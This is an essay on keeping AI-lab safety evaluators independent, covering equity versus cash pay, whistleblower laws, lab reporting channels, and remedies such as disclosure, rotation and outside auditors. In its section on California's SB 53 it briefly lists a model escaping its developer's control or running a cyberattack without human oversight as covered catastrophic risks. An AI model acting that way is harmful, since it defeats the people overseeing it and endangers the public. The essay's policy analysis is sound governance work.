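A rule requiring cash pay for risk evaluators could cover the people who design the tests, everyone who works on safeguards, or the executives who make the final decision. One commenter wanted to remove profit-linked equity from all technical and policy staff, because their shared outlook influences the company's direction. A narrower rule would be cheaper but would complicate transfers, because an engineer who joined the evaluation team for six months would need a new contract.

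Supporters of cash pay answer that a lab should know who is responsible for its risk assessments anyway. Labs could start with the roles described in their own policies. At Anthropic, a cash-pay rule could cover the experts who draft its Risk Reports and the officer who shares in approving them. At OpenAI, it could cover the Safety Advisory Group and the people who run the company's tests. The rule would still miss a senior researcher who influences the decision informally.

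The rule would also have to cover stock that people already own. If the lab switched Ruth to cash tomorrow, she would still have 100,000 shares.

### Costly signals

One argument for paying safety staff in stock is that it makes their objections more believable. If a safety employee owns $8.3 million in shares and still asks the lab to delay a launch, her colleagues can see that she isn't asking lightly, because a delay could lower the value of her shares. Her request is a costly signal, meaning that it persuades others because she could lose money by making it.

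Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 launches are dangerous, and that owning stock makes Ruth slower to object to any launch, dangerous or safe. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Ruth owns stock | Ruth earns only cash |
|---|---:|---:|
| Objections to the 100 dangerous launches | 60 | 90 |
| Objections to the 900 safe launches | 27 | 81 |
| Chance that an objection is correct | 69% | 53% |

If managers act on every objection, paying Ruth in cash stops 30 more dangerous launches but causes 54 more needless delays. But if managers stop a launch only when they think it is more than 60% likely to be dangerous, they would act on Ruth's objections only if she owned stock. Paying her in cash would then mean that her objections stopped no dangerous launches.

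Cash therefore helps most at a lab where evaluators hesitate to object, and could backfire at one where managers don't listen.

The example also assumes that managers have no evidence except Ruth's word. In practice they can read her results and ask someone else to rerun the tests, which would expose many of the false alarms. And if the lab has decided in advance which results will stop a launch, Ruth doesn't need to prove she is sincere. The person who raised the costly-signal objection agreed that a good system would work like this, but didn't expect the labs to have one. They still concluded that the labs should pay risk evaluators in cash.

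When an employee with stock warns of extinction, the warning is also more convincing only to people who understand that the employee is risking money. Many members of the public think AI companies talk about extinction because it is good for business, so they may not realise this. One commenter therefore thought that a speaker without stock would be more convincing outside the company, while a speaker with stock could tell colleagues that they all faced the same financial risk.

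Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 suggests that the public notices when someone gives up money. Axios put his lost equity in its headline and contrasted him with researchers, particularly from Google, who had resigned over safety after years of work, presumably after their stock had vested. Coxon could give up equity only because Anthropic had offered him stock. But an evaluator who resigned from a job paying $1.9 million a year in cash would also give up a lot.

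### Would cash make evaluators outsiders?

Another objection is that staff who are paid differently may not feel like part of the same team. An engineer whose shares have just fallen might accept a delay requested by a safety evaluator whose shares have fallen too. If the evaluator owns no shares, the engineer can say that delays cost the evaluator nothing. Colleagues might also start to see evaluators as a rival "AI safety" camp inside the company.

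This could well happen, but the loyalty that makes engineers listen to Ruth also makes her reluctant to upset them. Companies already pay salespeople and lawyers differently from engineers without making them outcasts. The risk seems greatest if the lab makes cash optional, because choosing it would then look like a lack of confidence in the company. If the lab paid every evaluator in cash, nobody could infer Ruth's opinions from her contract.

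### A researcher who took the stock

The critic returned to the subject in November 2025, when a researcher announced that they were joining Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude. The critic asked why the researcher felt comfortable accepting equity. Someone in that job might have to conclude that further training or release was unsafe, and the critic thought that, as a basic precaution, they should not stand to lose a fortune by saying so.

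The researcher agreed that the conflict was real. They thought stock could bias an employee's judgment and could do harm even without bias, because the best decision for a shareholder may not be the best one for the world. They noted that leaders have the most equity and influence, and that people without stock may still keep quiet to protect a salary.

Even so, the researcher didn't want to turn down that much money lightly. They could donate some of it, and they wanted financial security, the freedom to change careers or fund their own projects, and the means to help their family and perhaps raise children. They decided to accept the equity for now while taking other precautions, and to give it up later if their role or the wider situation changed enough.

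This answer is unusually frank, but the researcher will have to decide whether to keep the stock after owning it for longer and spending more time among colleagues who own it too. If the stock has biased them by then, it may also bias that decision.

In this discussion, the Anthropic employee who thought equity barely affected their own judgment guessed that choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco affects a person's views on AI at least ten times as much as equity does. They had once thought about giving up all their equity, mainly so that the company would have at least one employee visibly free of financial bias if a crisis came. They thought this reason applied more strongly to the new researcher, and that refusing the stock might have been wise.

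The employee had made a legally binding pledge to give half their equity to charity, and argued that whether they kept or refused the equity made little difference even to their charitable motives for wanting Anthropic to succeed. Their colleagues planned to give far larger sums to similar causes, so the employee would want the company to succeed for the sake of those causes even if they owned no equity. If that is right, cash pay would do less to make employees independent if they have strong charitable aims than if they mainly want the money for themselves.

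### Four policies

The researcher separated four questions that people often treat as one. One is whether a lab should pay everyone in cash. This would remove the financial conflict for leaders and engineers as well as evaluators, and nobody would stand out. But paying Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees $1.5 million a year each in cash instead of stock would cost about $2 billion a quarter, compared with the adjusted operating profit of about $1.8 billion that Mowshowitz's figures imply for the third quarter.

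A lab could instead pay only its safety staff in cash, matching the total value of their colleagues' pay. This is close to the 2024 proposal and is the cheapest way to remove the conflict of interest without making safety work less attractive.

The researcher then asked whether a lab that rejects both policies should pay safety staff much less than other staff. Lower pay would give them less to lose, but it would also push people towards building more powerful models, especially the many strong researchers who are interested in safety but also care about money.

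Finally, colleagues and critics could expect safety staff to refuse their equity voluntarily. This needs no change in company policy, but the most conscientious people would lose money to protect everyone else. Ruth would have to give up $8.3 million, when the lab could get the same result by paying her the same value in another form. The people who refused would also tend to be those least likely to be swayed by money.

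### Other ways to loosen the tie

A lab that wants to keep paying in stock has several partial remedies. The table applies them to Ruth's 100,000 shares at $83 each, ignoring tax and the salary she would lose by leaving.

| Arrangement | Loss if the share price falls 10% | Loss if she leaves |
|---|---:|---:|
| No change | $830,000 | $4.15 million |
| Cash on the same vesting schedule | $0 | $4.15 million |
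| Cash paid monthly | $0 | $0 |
| Vested shares sold and the money put in a broad fund | $415,000 | $4.15 million |
| Preset plan that has sold half the vested shares | $622,500 | $4.15 million |
| Vested shares in a trust that has sold none | $830,000 | $4.15 million |
| Half the vested shares given to charity | $622,500 | $4.15 million |
| All shares vest at once and she keeps them | $830,000 | $0 |
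| All shares vest at once and she sells them | $0 | $0 |

Diversifying is the most familiar remedy. Ruth could sell her vested shares when the lock-up allows and buy a fund that holds hundreds of companies. Some of those companies would also depend on AI, but her findings would rarely change the fund's price much. But she can't sell her unvested shares, so she would still have half her original exposure to her employer's share price.

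A preset selling plan sells shares on a schedule that the owner fixes in advance. If she sets up the plan in good faith, US law allows the sales to continue even if she later learns secret information. Without one, Ruth might have to hold her shares for as long as a dangerous test result stayed confidential.

In July 2026 Anthropic was considering requiring all employees to sell stock through such plans, according to The Standard's *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO The Information reports*. It is unclear whether the company went ahead. The idea is unusual. Only 13% of S&P 100 companies require or encourage even their directors and executives to trade solely through these plans, according to 董's *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例*. Anthropic reportedly wanted to keep sharing information freely among its staff after the listing. That would help safety staff,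 who need to know what other teams are doing. But a plan that sells over two years leaves Ruth exposed to the share price for much of that time.

In a blind trust, a trustee decides when to sell assets without telling the owner. A safety employee who put her shares in one would still remember what she put in, so the trust would do little for her independence until she knew the trustee had sold them. US government ethics rules follow the same reasoning and generally treat officials as still owning the original assets until the trustee reports selling them.

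A binding donation removes Ruth's private interest in the shares she gives away but gives the charity a stake in the price.

Faster vesting would reduce how much money Ruth loses by leaving, which matters most in her case, but her pay would still depend on the share price. If the lab let her shares vest every month and sold them for her the same day, the result would be almost the same as paying her in cash. A lab that can't change its pay system for one team could probably still arrange this.

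One commenter suggested "windfall equity", which would pay out only if the company or the world built AI that safely made life much better. This seems to suit an evaluator's job better, but she would get nothing if nobody built the technology. Suppose Ruth would receive $10 million, and that without a pause there is a 90% chance that someone builds AI capable of this in her working life and a 90% chance that it then goes well. Her expected reward is $8.1 million. If a pause raised the chance of the AI going well to 98% but cut the chance of it being built to 50%, her expected reward would fall to $4.9 million, even though the pause had made the AI safer.

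Another commenter proposed paying evaluators nothing until they could prove they were right about a danger, and then giving them a huge prize. Others replied that this would exclude anyone without savings and make evaluators easy to pressure while they waited for the money. A prize works well for a software flaw that others can reproduce in an afternoon, but it would work badly if Ruth prevented a disaster by stopping a launch, because she would struggle to prove that the disaster would have happened.

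### What auditors and banks do

Auditors have been subject to a stock ban for decades. US securities rules bar people on an audit team, their supervisors and their close families from owning any shares in the company being audited. The ban also covers partners in the lead auditor's office and some people who sell the client other services. Coverage depends on who could influence the audit, and a lab could use a similar test to decide which staff to pay in cash.

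A ban on holding stock needs enforcement. In January 2000 the SEC published a review of the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers that recorded 8,064 violations of independence rules, many of them investments in clients. Of the firm's 2,698 partners, 1,301 admitted at least one violation. The violations show that professionals can neglect a clear rule when nobody checks their investments, though they don't show that any particular audit was wrong.

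The ban also leaves a larger conflict in place, because the client pays the audit firm. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million in fees from the energy company Enron in 2000, the year before Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. Those fees gave the audit team a reason to want to keep the client, even if its members owned no Enron shares. There is little direct evidence of how much the stock ban itself improves audits, partly because it applies to every firm, so there are no similar auditors without a ban to compare against.

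In 2009 international regulators agreed that banks should pay risk and compliance staff independently of the business areas they oversee. European Union law likewise ties these employees' bonuses to the goals of their own jobs. Under these rules, a compliance officer shouldn't earn more because the traders she checks had a good year.

These rules don't forbid stock. At large European banks, the heads of risk and compliance must normally take at least half of any bonus in shares or similar instruments, and wait years for part of it. Regulators wanted senior staff to lose money if the bank later got into trouble. That makes more sense at a bank with many businesses, where stopping one trade barely moves the share price. At a lab that earns nearly all its money from a few models, stock ties Ruth's pay closely to the launches she has to judge. Google DeepMind is closer to the bank, because its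 staff receive shares in Alphabet, which has many other businesses.

In an experiment with bank loan officers in India, *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2015) found that experienced officers rated the same loans as less risky when their pay depended less on avoiding bad loans. Rewarding officers for loans that were repaid and penalising them for defaults made them examine applications more carefully, but the effect was weaker when payment was delayed. Loan officers find out fairly soon who has defaulted, whereas Ruth may never learn whether she was right.

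Paying risk staff well may matter too. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) found that US banks with stronger risk management before the financial crisis were less exposed to extreme losses. Its measure of risk management included the chief risk officer's pay relative to the chief executive's. Cautious banks may pay their risk officers more, so this doesn't prove that higher pay made the banks safer. But it is evidence against paying a lab's evaluators less to make them independent.

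### What the labs have done so far

No leading AI lab appears to have announced cash-only pay for its risk evaluators. OpenAI offered equity when it advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, and Anthropic offered it to the researcher who joined the month before.

The labs have gone further with the people who oversee them. Anthropic wants its trustees to have no financial interest in the company. Not For Private Gain describes a duty of OpenAI's directors that is weaker because it governs their reasons for safety decisions rather than what they own.

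Anthropic has tried to hire people who can resist financial incentives. Fore quotes an anonymous candidate who, when interviewers asked about the stock falling to zero for the sake of safety, "said no, I would not be happy". The answer is understandable, and an honest evaluator might well give it. Paying safety staff in cash would protect the company even if it hired that person.

### What cash can't fix

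Paying Ruth in cash would remove her financial interest in the share price, but it could make her more dependent on her job. With a salary of $400,000 and another $1.5 million in cash instead of stock, she would lose $1.9 million a year if the lab dismissed her and she couldn't find similar work. A guarantee of two years' pay after dismissal would help, although a manager could still pass her over for promotion. She would still want her colleagues to like her and hear every day that a worse company will win if hers slows down.

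If Ruth were paid in cash, the people who decide what to do with her report would still hold stock. A 10% fall from the listing price would cost Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about $2 billion on paper. If Anthropic could remove only one person's financial interest in its release decisions, it would do better to choose Amodei than Ruth.

Paying safety staff in cash might not change much. Sam Altman told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, though he later acknowledged a small indirect interest through an investment fund. Jan Leike still resigned over the company's approach to safety in May 2024.

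## Which laws and company rules protect employees who object?

A lab that pays its evaluators in cash can still dismiss them for objecting. Whether that is legal depends on where they work, what they report and whom they tell. Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish people for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, but the United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that federal law protects private-sector workers mainly when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, which usually don't include the subjects of AI safety warnings.

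### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to companies that train the largest models. It protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Ruth qualifies, but Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, probably would not have. The definition doesn't mention contractors or former employees.

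A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety even if the company has broken no law. But the danger must come from a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That incident must involve the model doing one of a few specified things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

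The employee can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. These provisions don't protect her if she goes to a journalist or an independent expert.

If a company retaliates against an employee for her report, she can sue. She has to show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can grant a temporary order while the case continues, and the company can't suspend that order by appealing.

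Ruth is worried about a biological weapon, which is a danger the law covers. She needs reasonable cause for her belief, but she doesn't have to be right. However, she suspects a faulty grading script explains two of her three worrying runs, and the company's lawyers could use her notes to argue that she had no reasonable cause to believe there was a substantial danger.

Ruth might do better to report that her lab broke its own commitments. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If her lab launches the model without the extra safeguards its framework requires, or misleads the public about her results, she can report a violation without showing that the model is dangerous. Her protection depends on how the company worded its framework. A vague framework is hard to violate, and the company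 can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Serious dangers can also fall outside SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell whose account is true. Even if hers is, SB 53 would probably not have covered her warning, because harm to children who use a chatbot rarely fits the definition. California's older whistleblower law would have helped only if she had reasonable cause to believe something illegal was happening.

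### New York and Illinois

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, does not protect employees who object. The final version covers transparency, incident reporting and penalties but has no whistleblower provisions. Some summaries get this wrong, including one in the National Law Review that describes a ban on retaliation.

New York's general whistleblower law fills much of the gap. It covers reports of dangerous as well as illegal activity. In 2021 the state extended it to contractors and former employees (Bloomberg Law, *New York Expands Whistleblower Law to Shield Contractors*, 2021). An employee who reasonably believed there was a violation is protected even if she was mistaken, according to a summary on JD Supra. A danger has to be substantial and specific, but it doesn't have to threaten 50 people. An evaluator in a lab's New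 York office may therefore have broader protection than Ruth has in California.

Illinois passed its own law in July 2026, which also takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Large developers there will have to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem, and give directors quarterly summaries. California's SB 53 already requires all of this, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the Illinois requirements as an advance on California's.

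### Britain and the European Union

Google DeepMind is based in London, where the Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 protects workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger and that reporting it is in the public interest. The danger doesn't have to be illegal or catastrophic. British tribunals can award unlimited compensation to people dismissed for whistleblowing.

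The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It protects employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants if they had reasonable grounds to believe that what they reported was true. They can report a breach that hasn't happened yet but very probably will, and they can go to the authorities without telling the company first. The EU's AI Office opened a channel for anonymous reports in November 2025.

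The directive covers breaches of EU rules, including conduct that defeats their purpose, so it doesn't cover a danger that involves no such breach. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. If the company ignored Ruth's results and launched anyway, it might well breach that duty, even if no California law forbade the launch.

The directive also protects European employees who go public if the authorities have failed to act in time, or if the employees have reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. Employees who suffer retaliation are entitled to full compensation under national law. It is much less clear how the directive would help Ruth if she worked in San Francisco for an American company, because she would need a European court to enforce her rights against an employer abroad.

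### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would cover current and former employees and contractors across the country. They could report to a regulator, the Justice Department, Congress or someone at the company with the power to act. A company could not make them waive these rights or take a dispute to private arbitration first.

The bill protects reports of security lapses that could let someone steal an advanced AI system, violations of federal law, and "any failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest of the current proposals because it covers dangers that are not illegal. But the wording might not protect Ruth when she first tells her manager about the three runs. The company hasn't yet had a chance to respond, so its lawyers could argue that she wasn't reporting a failure.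 Congress could fix this by protecting reports of the danger itself.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is not yet law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and it was still in committee more than a year later, according to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026). In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment does not appear to have become law either.

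Another proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, could leave Californians with less protection than they have now. It would protect employees who report violations of federal AI laws, but would not require companies to set up anonymous reporting channels. It would also block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) names SB 53 among the laws most affected. California could argue that its whistleblower rules regulate employment rather than model development, but a court would have to decide.

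The table compares the main laws with the federal bill.

| Law | Contractors | Danger without a breach of law | Going to the press | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Not mentioned | Yes, if catastrophic | No | Yes |
| New York's general law | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| British law | Many | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| EU directive | Yes | Only if it defeats the purpose of EU rules | Sometimes | Yes |
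| Federal bill | Yes | Yes, if the company fails to respond | No | No |

### Would Ruth get her shares back?

Dismissal would cost Ruth her unvested shares, worth $4.15 million. SB 53 doesn't specify whether a company must compensate for such a loss. It mentions court orders and legal fees, and leaves people free to use other laws. American courts have counted lost stock as damages in other dismissal cases, so Ruth would have an argument, but she might have to prove she would have stayed long enough to earn the shares. An early court order reinstating her could be worth more to her than damages, because her shares might then continue to vest.

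The federal bill provides for reinstatement, twice the back pay owed and compensation for other losses, but it doesn't mention equity. Suppose Ruth wins after two years without work, during which she would have earned $800,000 in salary and all her remaining shares would have vested. If a court treats the shares as back pay, it doubles their value along with her salary, and she receives $9.9 million. If it treats the shares as an ordinary loss, she receives $5.75 million. If it leaves them out, she receives $1.6 million, about a third of what she lost.

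Even a generous law only reduces the risk. If Ruth thinks she has a 40% chance of recovering the full value of those shares in court, her expected loss from leaving falls from $415,000 to $249,000. She would also spend years on the case and be known as someone who sues her employer.

The federal bill also forbids employers from discriminating "in any other manner", which should cover a smaller stock grant the next year, though retaliation of this kind would be hard to prove. A lab could protect Ruth better than any of these laws by writing into her stock contract that her shares will keep vesting while an independent investigator looks into a claim of retaliation.

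### What the labs promise

The "right to warn" letter of June 2024 is a useful standard for judging the labs' own policies. Its signers wanted a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They also wanted companies not to punish people who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

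OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy later that year. Staff can use an anonymous hotline, and the company promises not to retaliate against them or stop them from going to government agencies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says that any employee can use the policy to report a suspected breach of the framework, and that the company will investigate.

Anthropic has promised in its scaling policy since 2024 that staff can anonymously report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer. This is awkward for an evaluator who objects to a launch, because the same officer helps approve the Risk Report supporting it. Anthropic therefore promised a way to take complaints about the officer's conduct to the board. Google's code of conduct forbids retaliation against workers who report possible violations of the law, the code or company policy, but it is a general company code.

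The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, graded the leading AI companies in July 2025 and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. The full text matters because a company can promise not to retaliate but define a legitimate concern so narrowly that the promise covers very little.

California has since set a minimum for all the large developers. They must accept good-faith reports through an anonymous channel and share them with their directors every quarter, except that a director accused in a report doesn't receive it. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed the secure channel and the duty to tell employees about their rights. But if an employee objects a week before a launch, the directors may not receive the quarterly report until long after it.

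The labs have therefore accepted part of what the letter's signers wanted. Anonymous internal reports can reach the board, and staff can go to the government. But none of these companies appears to promise to protect someone who gives confidential test results to an independent expert or the public.

Anonymity may offer little protection in a small team. Only a few people at the lab know about the three runs, and only Ruth has been asking for a longer trial, so her managers would recognise her report at once.

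### What makes people come forward

Research on other industries suggests that money can matter a great deal in whistleblowing. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than either auditors or the SEC.

In health care, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the False Claims Act, which gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money recovered. Health care companies often bill the government, so their employees are more likely to qualify. The industries differ in other ways too, but the gap is large and the explanation is plausible.

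The same study shows why people might want a reward. Among the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. These are the employees' own accounts, and people who stayed anonymous may have fared better.

In a later study, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that stronger financial incentives led to more lawsuits under the False Claims Act. The government also joined a larger share of them, and more ended in settlements, which we wouldn't expect if the money mainly attracted people with baseless claims.

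In survey experiments with more than 2,000 employees, Feldman and Lobel (2010) found that financial rewards could be unnecessary or even counterproductive when people already felt a strong moral duty to report. Many safety researchers took their jobs because they fear what AI could do, so a small reward might insult them without making up for what they would lose by reporting.

Employees who object may care more about whether anyone will listen than about retaliation. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which protects federal employees from unfair treatment, surveyed government staff in 2010 and found that they cared more about whether their agency would act on a report than about any unpleasant consequences for themselves. If Ruth feels the same way, the monthly updates that California requires could encourage her more than a stronger ban on retaliation. These were survey answers, though,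 and people may like to think they are braver than they are.

A reward modelled on existing programmes would work badly at AI labs. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. SB 53 offers no reward, and its largest penalty is $1 million per violation. Even 30% of that would be $300,000, about 7% of the stock that Ruth could lose. The draft Great American AI Act would treat each day of a violation as a separate offence, so a month-long violation could cost a company $30 million. The same percentages would then yield a reward of $3 million to $9 million, roughly the size of Ruth's holdings.

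But if the launch is legal, there is no penalty to share. A government could pay Ruth for a useful warning from public funds, but this would face the same problem of proof as the proposed prize for evaluators. A large reward would also give evaluators a financial interest in finding danger. Compensating them for what they lose through retaliation seems better, because they would lose less by being honest but wouldn't profit from raising an alarm.

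### False alarms, secrets and trust

Critics of whistleblower protection worry that it encourages false reports. Some will be honest mistakes, and a few may come from poor performers who expect to lose their jobs and want protection. SB 53 gives them some reason to try, because a company that dismisses someone after a report may need clear and convincing evidence that it would have done so anyway. A lab with good records of poor performance should be able to provide that evidence, but a manager without them may put off a justified dismissal. This problem is real but probably small in a team of 50 evaluators. If Ruth instead had to prove exactly why her manager dismissed her, most honest employees would be left without a remedy.

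Leaks are a more serious concern at an AI lab than at most companies, because Ruth's report might contain details useful to an attacker or a rival. California addresses this partly by protecting only reports to officials and people inside the company, and by exempting employees' reports from its public records law. The attorney general must also strongly consider security risks and trade secrets before passing a report to another part of government.

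These limits protect secrets, but they leave Ruth dependent on the people who receive her report. A lawyer in the attorney general's office may not know whether three runs out of ten is alarming. The attorney general must publish the first annual summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed by January 2027. It should give outsiders a first idea of how often safety staff use the law, though not of how many considered reporting and decided against it.

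The objection about trust comes from inside the labs. If engineers think anything they tell Ruth could reach a regulator, they may tell her less. Managers may also restrict who can see test results. Some of this would probably happen after a report that colleagues thought unfair.

Evidence from other companies is more reassuring about internal channels. Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed more than a million reports that employees of US public companies had made through internal hotlines. Companies whose staff used the hotlines more tended to face fewer lawsuits and pay smaller settlements. The hotlines may not be the cause, since well-run companies may have both more hotline reports and fewer scandals. But the pattern suggests that a lab's directors should worry more when staff don't use the hotline than when they use it often.

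## Can outside review, rotation or written commitments correct biased judgment?

Legal protection can't help if Ruth sincerely believes that her three worrying runs are noise. To catch this kind of mistake, a lab has to change how she interprets the results or get someone else to interpret them too. Auditors, doctors and nuclear inspectors face similar problems, and researchers have tested some of the remedies these professions use.

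### Disclosing the conflict

Ruth's report could begin by stating that she owns 100,000 shares in the company. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah write in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all conflict-of-interest policies include some form of disclosure. Disclosure costs almost nothing, and in theory it lets readers give less weight to what they are told.

However, *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. Volunteers saw jars of coins briefly and from a distance, guessed their value, and earned more for accurate guesses. Each received advice from someone who had examined the jar closely. Some advisers earned more if the volunteer's guess was accurate, and others if it was high.

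Advisers rewarded for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those rewarded for high guesses suggested about $20 when their conflict was secret and $24 when the volunteers knew about it. The volunteers discounted the advice more after a disclosure, but not enough to cancel the extra exaggeration. Their average guess rose from about $17 to $18, and they earned less.

Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated because they felt morally free to do so once they had given a warning, and also to make up for how much they expected their advice to be discounted. They examined both explanations further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

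These advisers were strangers with no reputation to protect. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment with advisers who did have reputations to protect, and still concluded that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) is more encouraging. Its advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, and more of them avoided it when they would have to disclose it. If that happened at a lab, some evaluators might sell their shares rather than declare them.

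In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) discuss why the experiments produced different results. Feedback, sanctions and professional norms may make disclosure less harmful in real life, but Cain and Banker argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Ruth isn't lying, so a reader who learns about her shares doesn't know how much to adjust her conclusion, if at all. The executives who read her report also own shares and may have the same bias.

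In the 2011 experiments, people discounted biased advice more accurately when they saw it side by side with unbiased advice. A lab could therefore make disclosure more useful by printing a second interpretation of Ruth's three runs, by someone with no stock, next to hers. Moore concluded in *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy* that institutions should try to eliminate conflicts, not just disclose them.

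### Limits on how long an inspector stays

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s. They have offices at the plant, walk through it every day and can see its records, but they work for the government. An inspector can normally stay at one plant for up to seven years. NRC rules also bar inspectors, their spouses and their young children from owning shares in the companies that run the plants.

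These limits address both money and familiarity, but there is little direct evidence that they work. They apply at every plant, so researchers can't compare these inspectors with similar ones who have no limits. Seven years is also a long time to spend with the same colleagues, given that Ruth's outlook changed in three.

The limits can't prevent failures like the NRC's best-known one, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In the autumn of 2001, NRC staff thought the plant might have dangerous cracks and drafted an order to shut it down for inspection by December 31. The owner wanted to wait for the next planned shutdown, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. In March, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a liner less than half an inch thick.

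The NRC's inspector general concluded that officials had made the decision largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC's chairman disputed this. If the inspector general was right, officials who owned no shares in the company still gave its finances a lot of weight. Most of the officials who made the decision worked at headquarters, where no limit on postings applied. The resident inspectors hadn't caught the corrosion, although it had been developing for years.

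Auditing provides better evidence on rotation. China requires the partners who sign a company's audit to hand it over after five years. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014, *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*) found that auditors there corrected companies' draft accounts more often in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first year. The new partner probably brought a fresh perspective, and the departing partner knew that someone else would soon read the files.

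A lab could rotate its safety evaluators every few years, for example from biological tests to cybersecurity tests. They would no longer have to judge safeguards they had defended in the past, but the lab would lose some of their knowledge of how the biological tests go wrong. They would also still have the same employer, colleagues and shares. The lab might lose less by leaving evaluators where they are and telling each one that a colleague from another team will reread two of their reports each year, without saying which two.

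### Six companies agree to hire auditors

On September 29, 2026, the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which creates no legal duties. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord calls for controls on dangerous behaviour by models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee them all.

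In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They aim to have the board committees meet by January 31, 2027. But there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

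Under the accord, the auditor should assess whether the company's controls work. That might not help in Ruth's case, because an auditor could confirm that the lab ran every test its policy requires and sent the results to the right people without asking whether she was right to call the three runs noise.

Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law built on five principles, one of which is that labs should host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that these evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow release decisions and talk to staff. An embedded evaluator could read the logs of all ten of Ruth's runs and ask her why she dismissed three of them.

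In October 2026, without waiting for a law, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can make them remove confidential details. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's listing documents that it would host evaluators whatever its rivals did, but would take the other steps to slow down only if the whole industry joined in.

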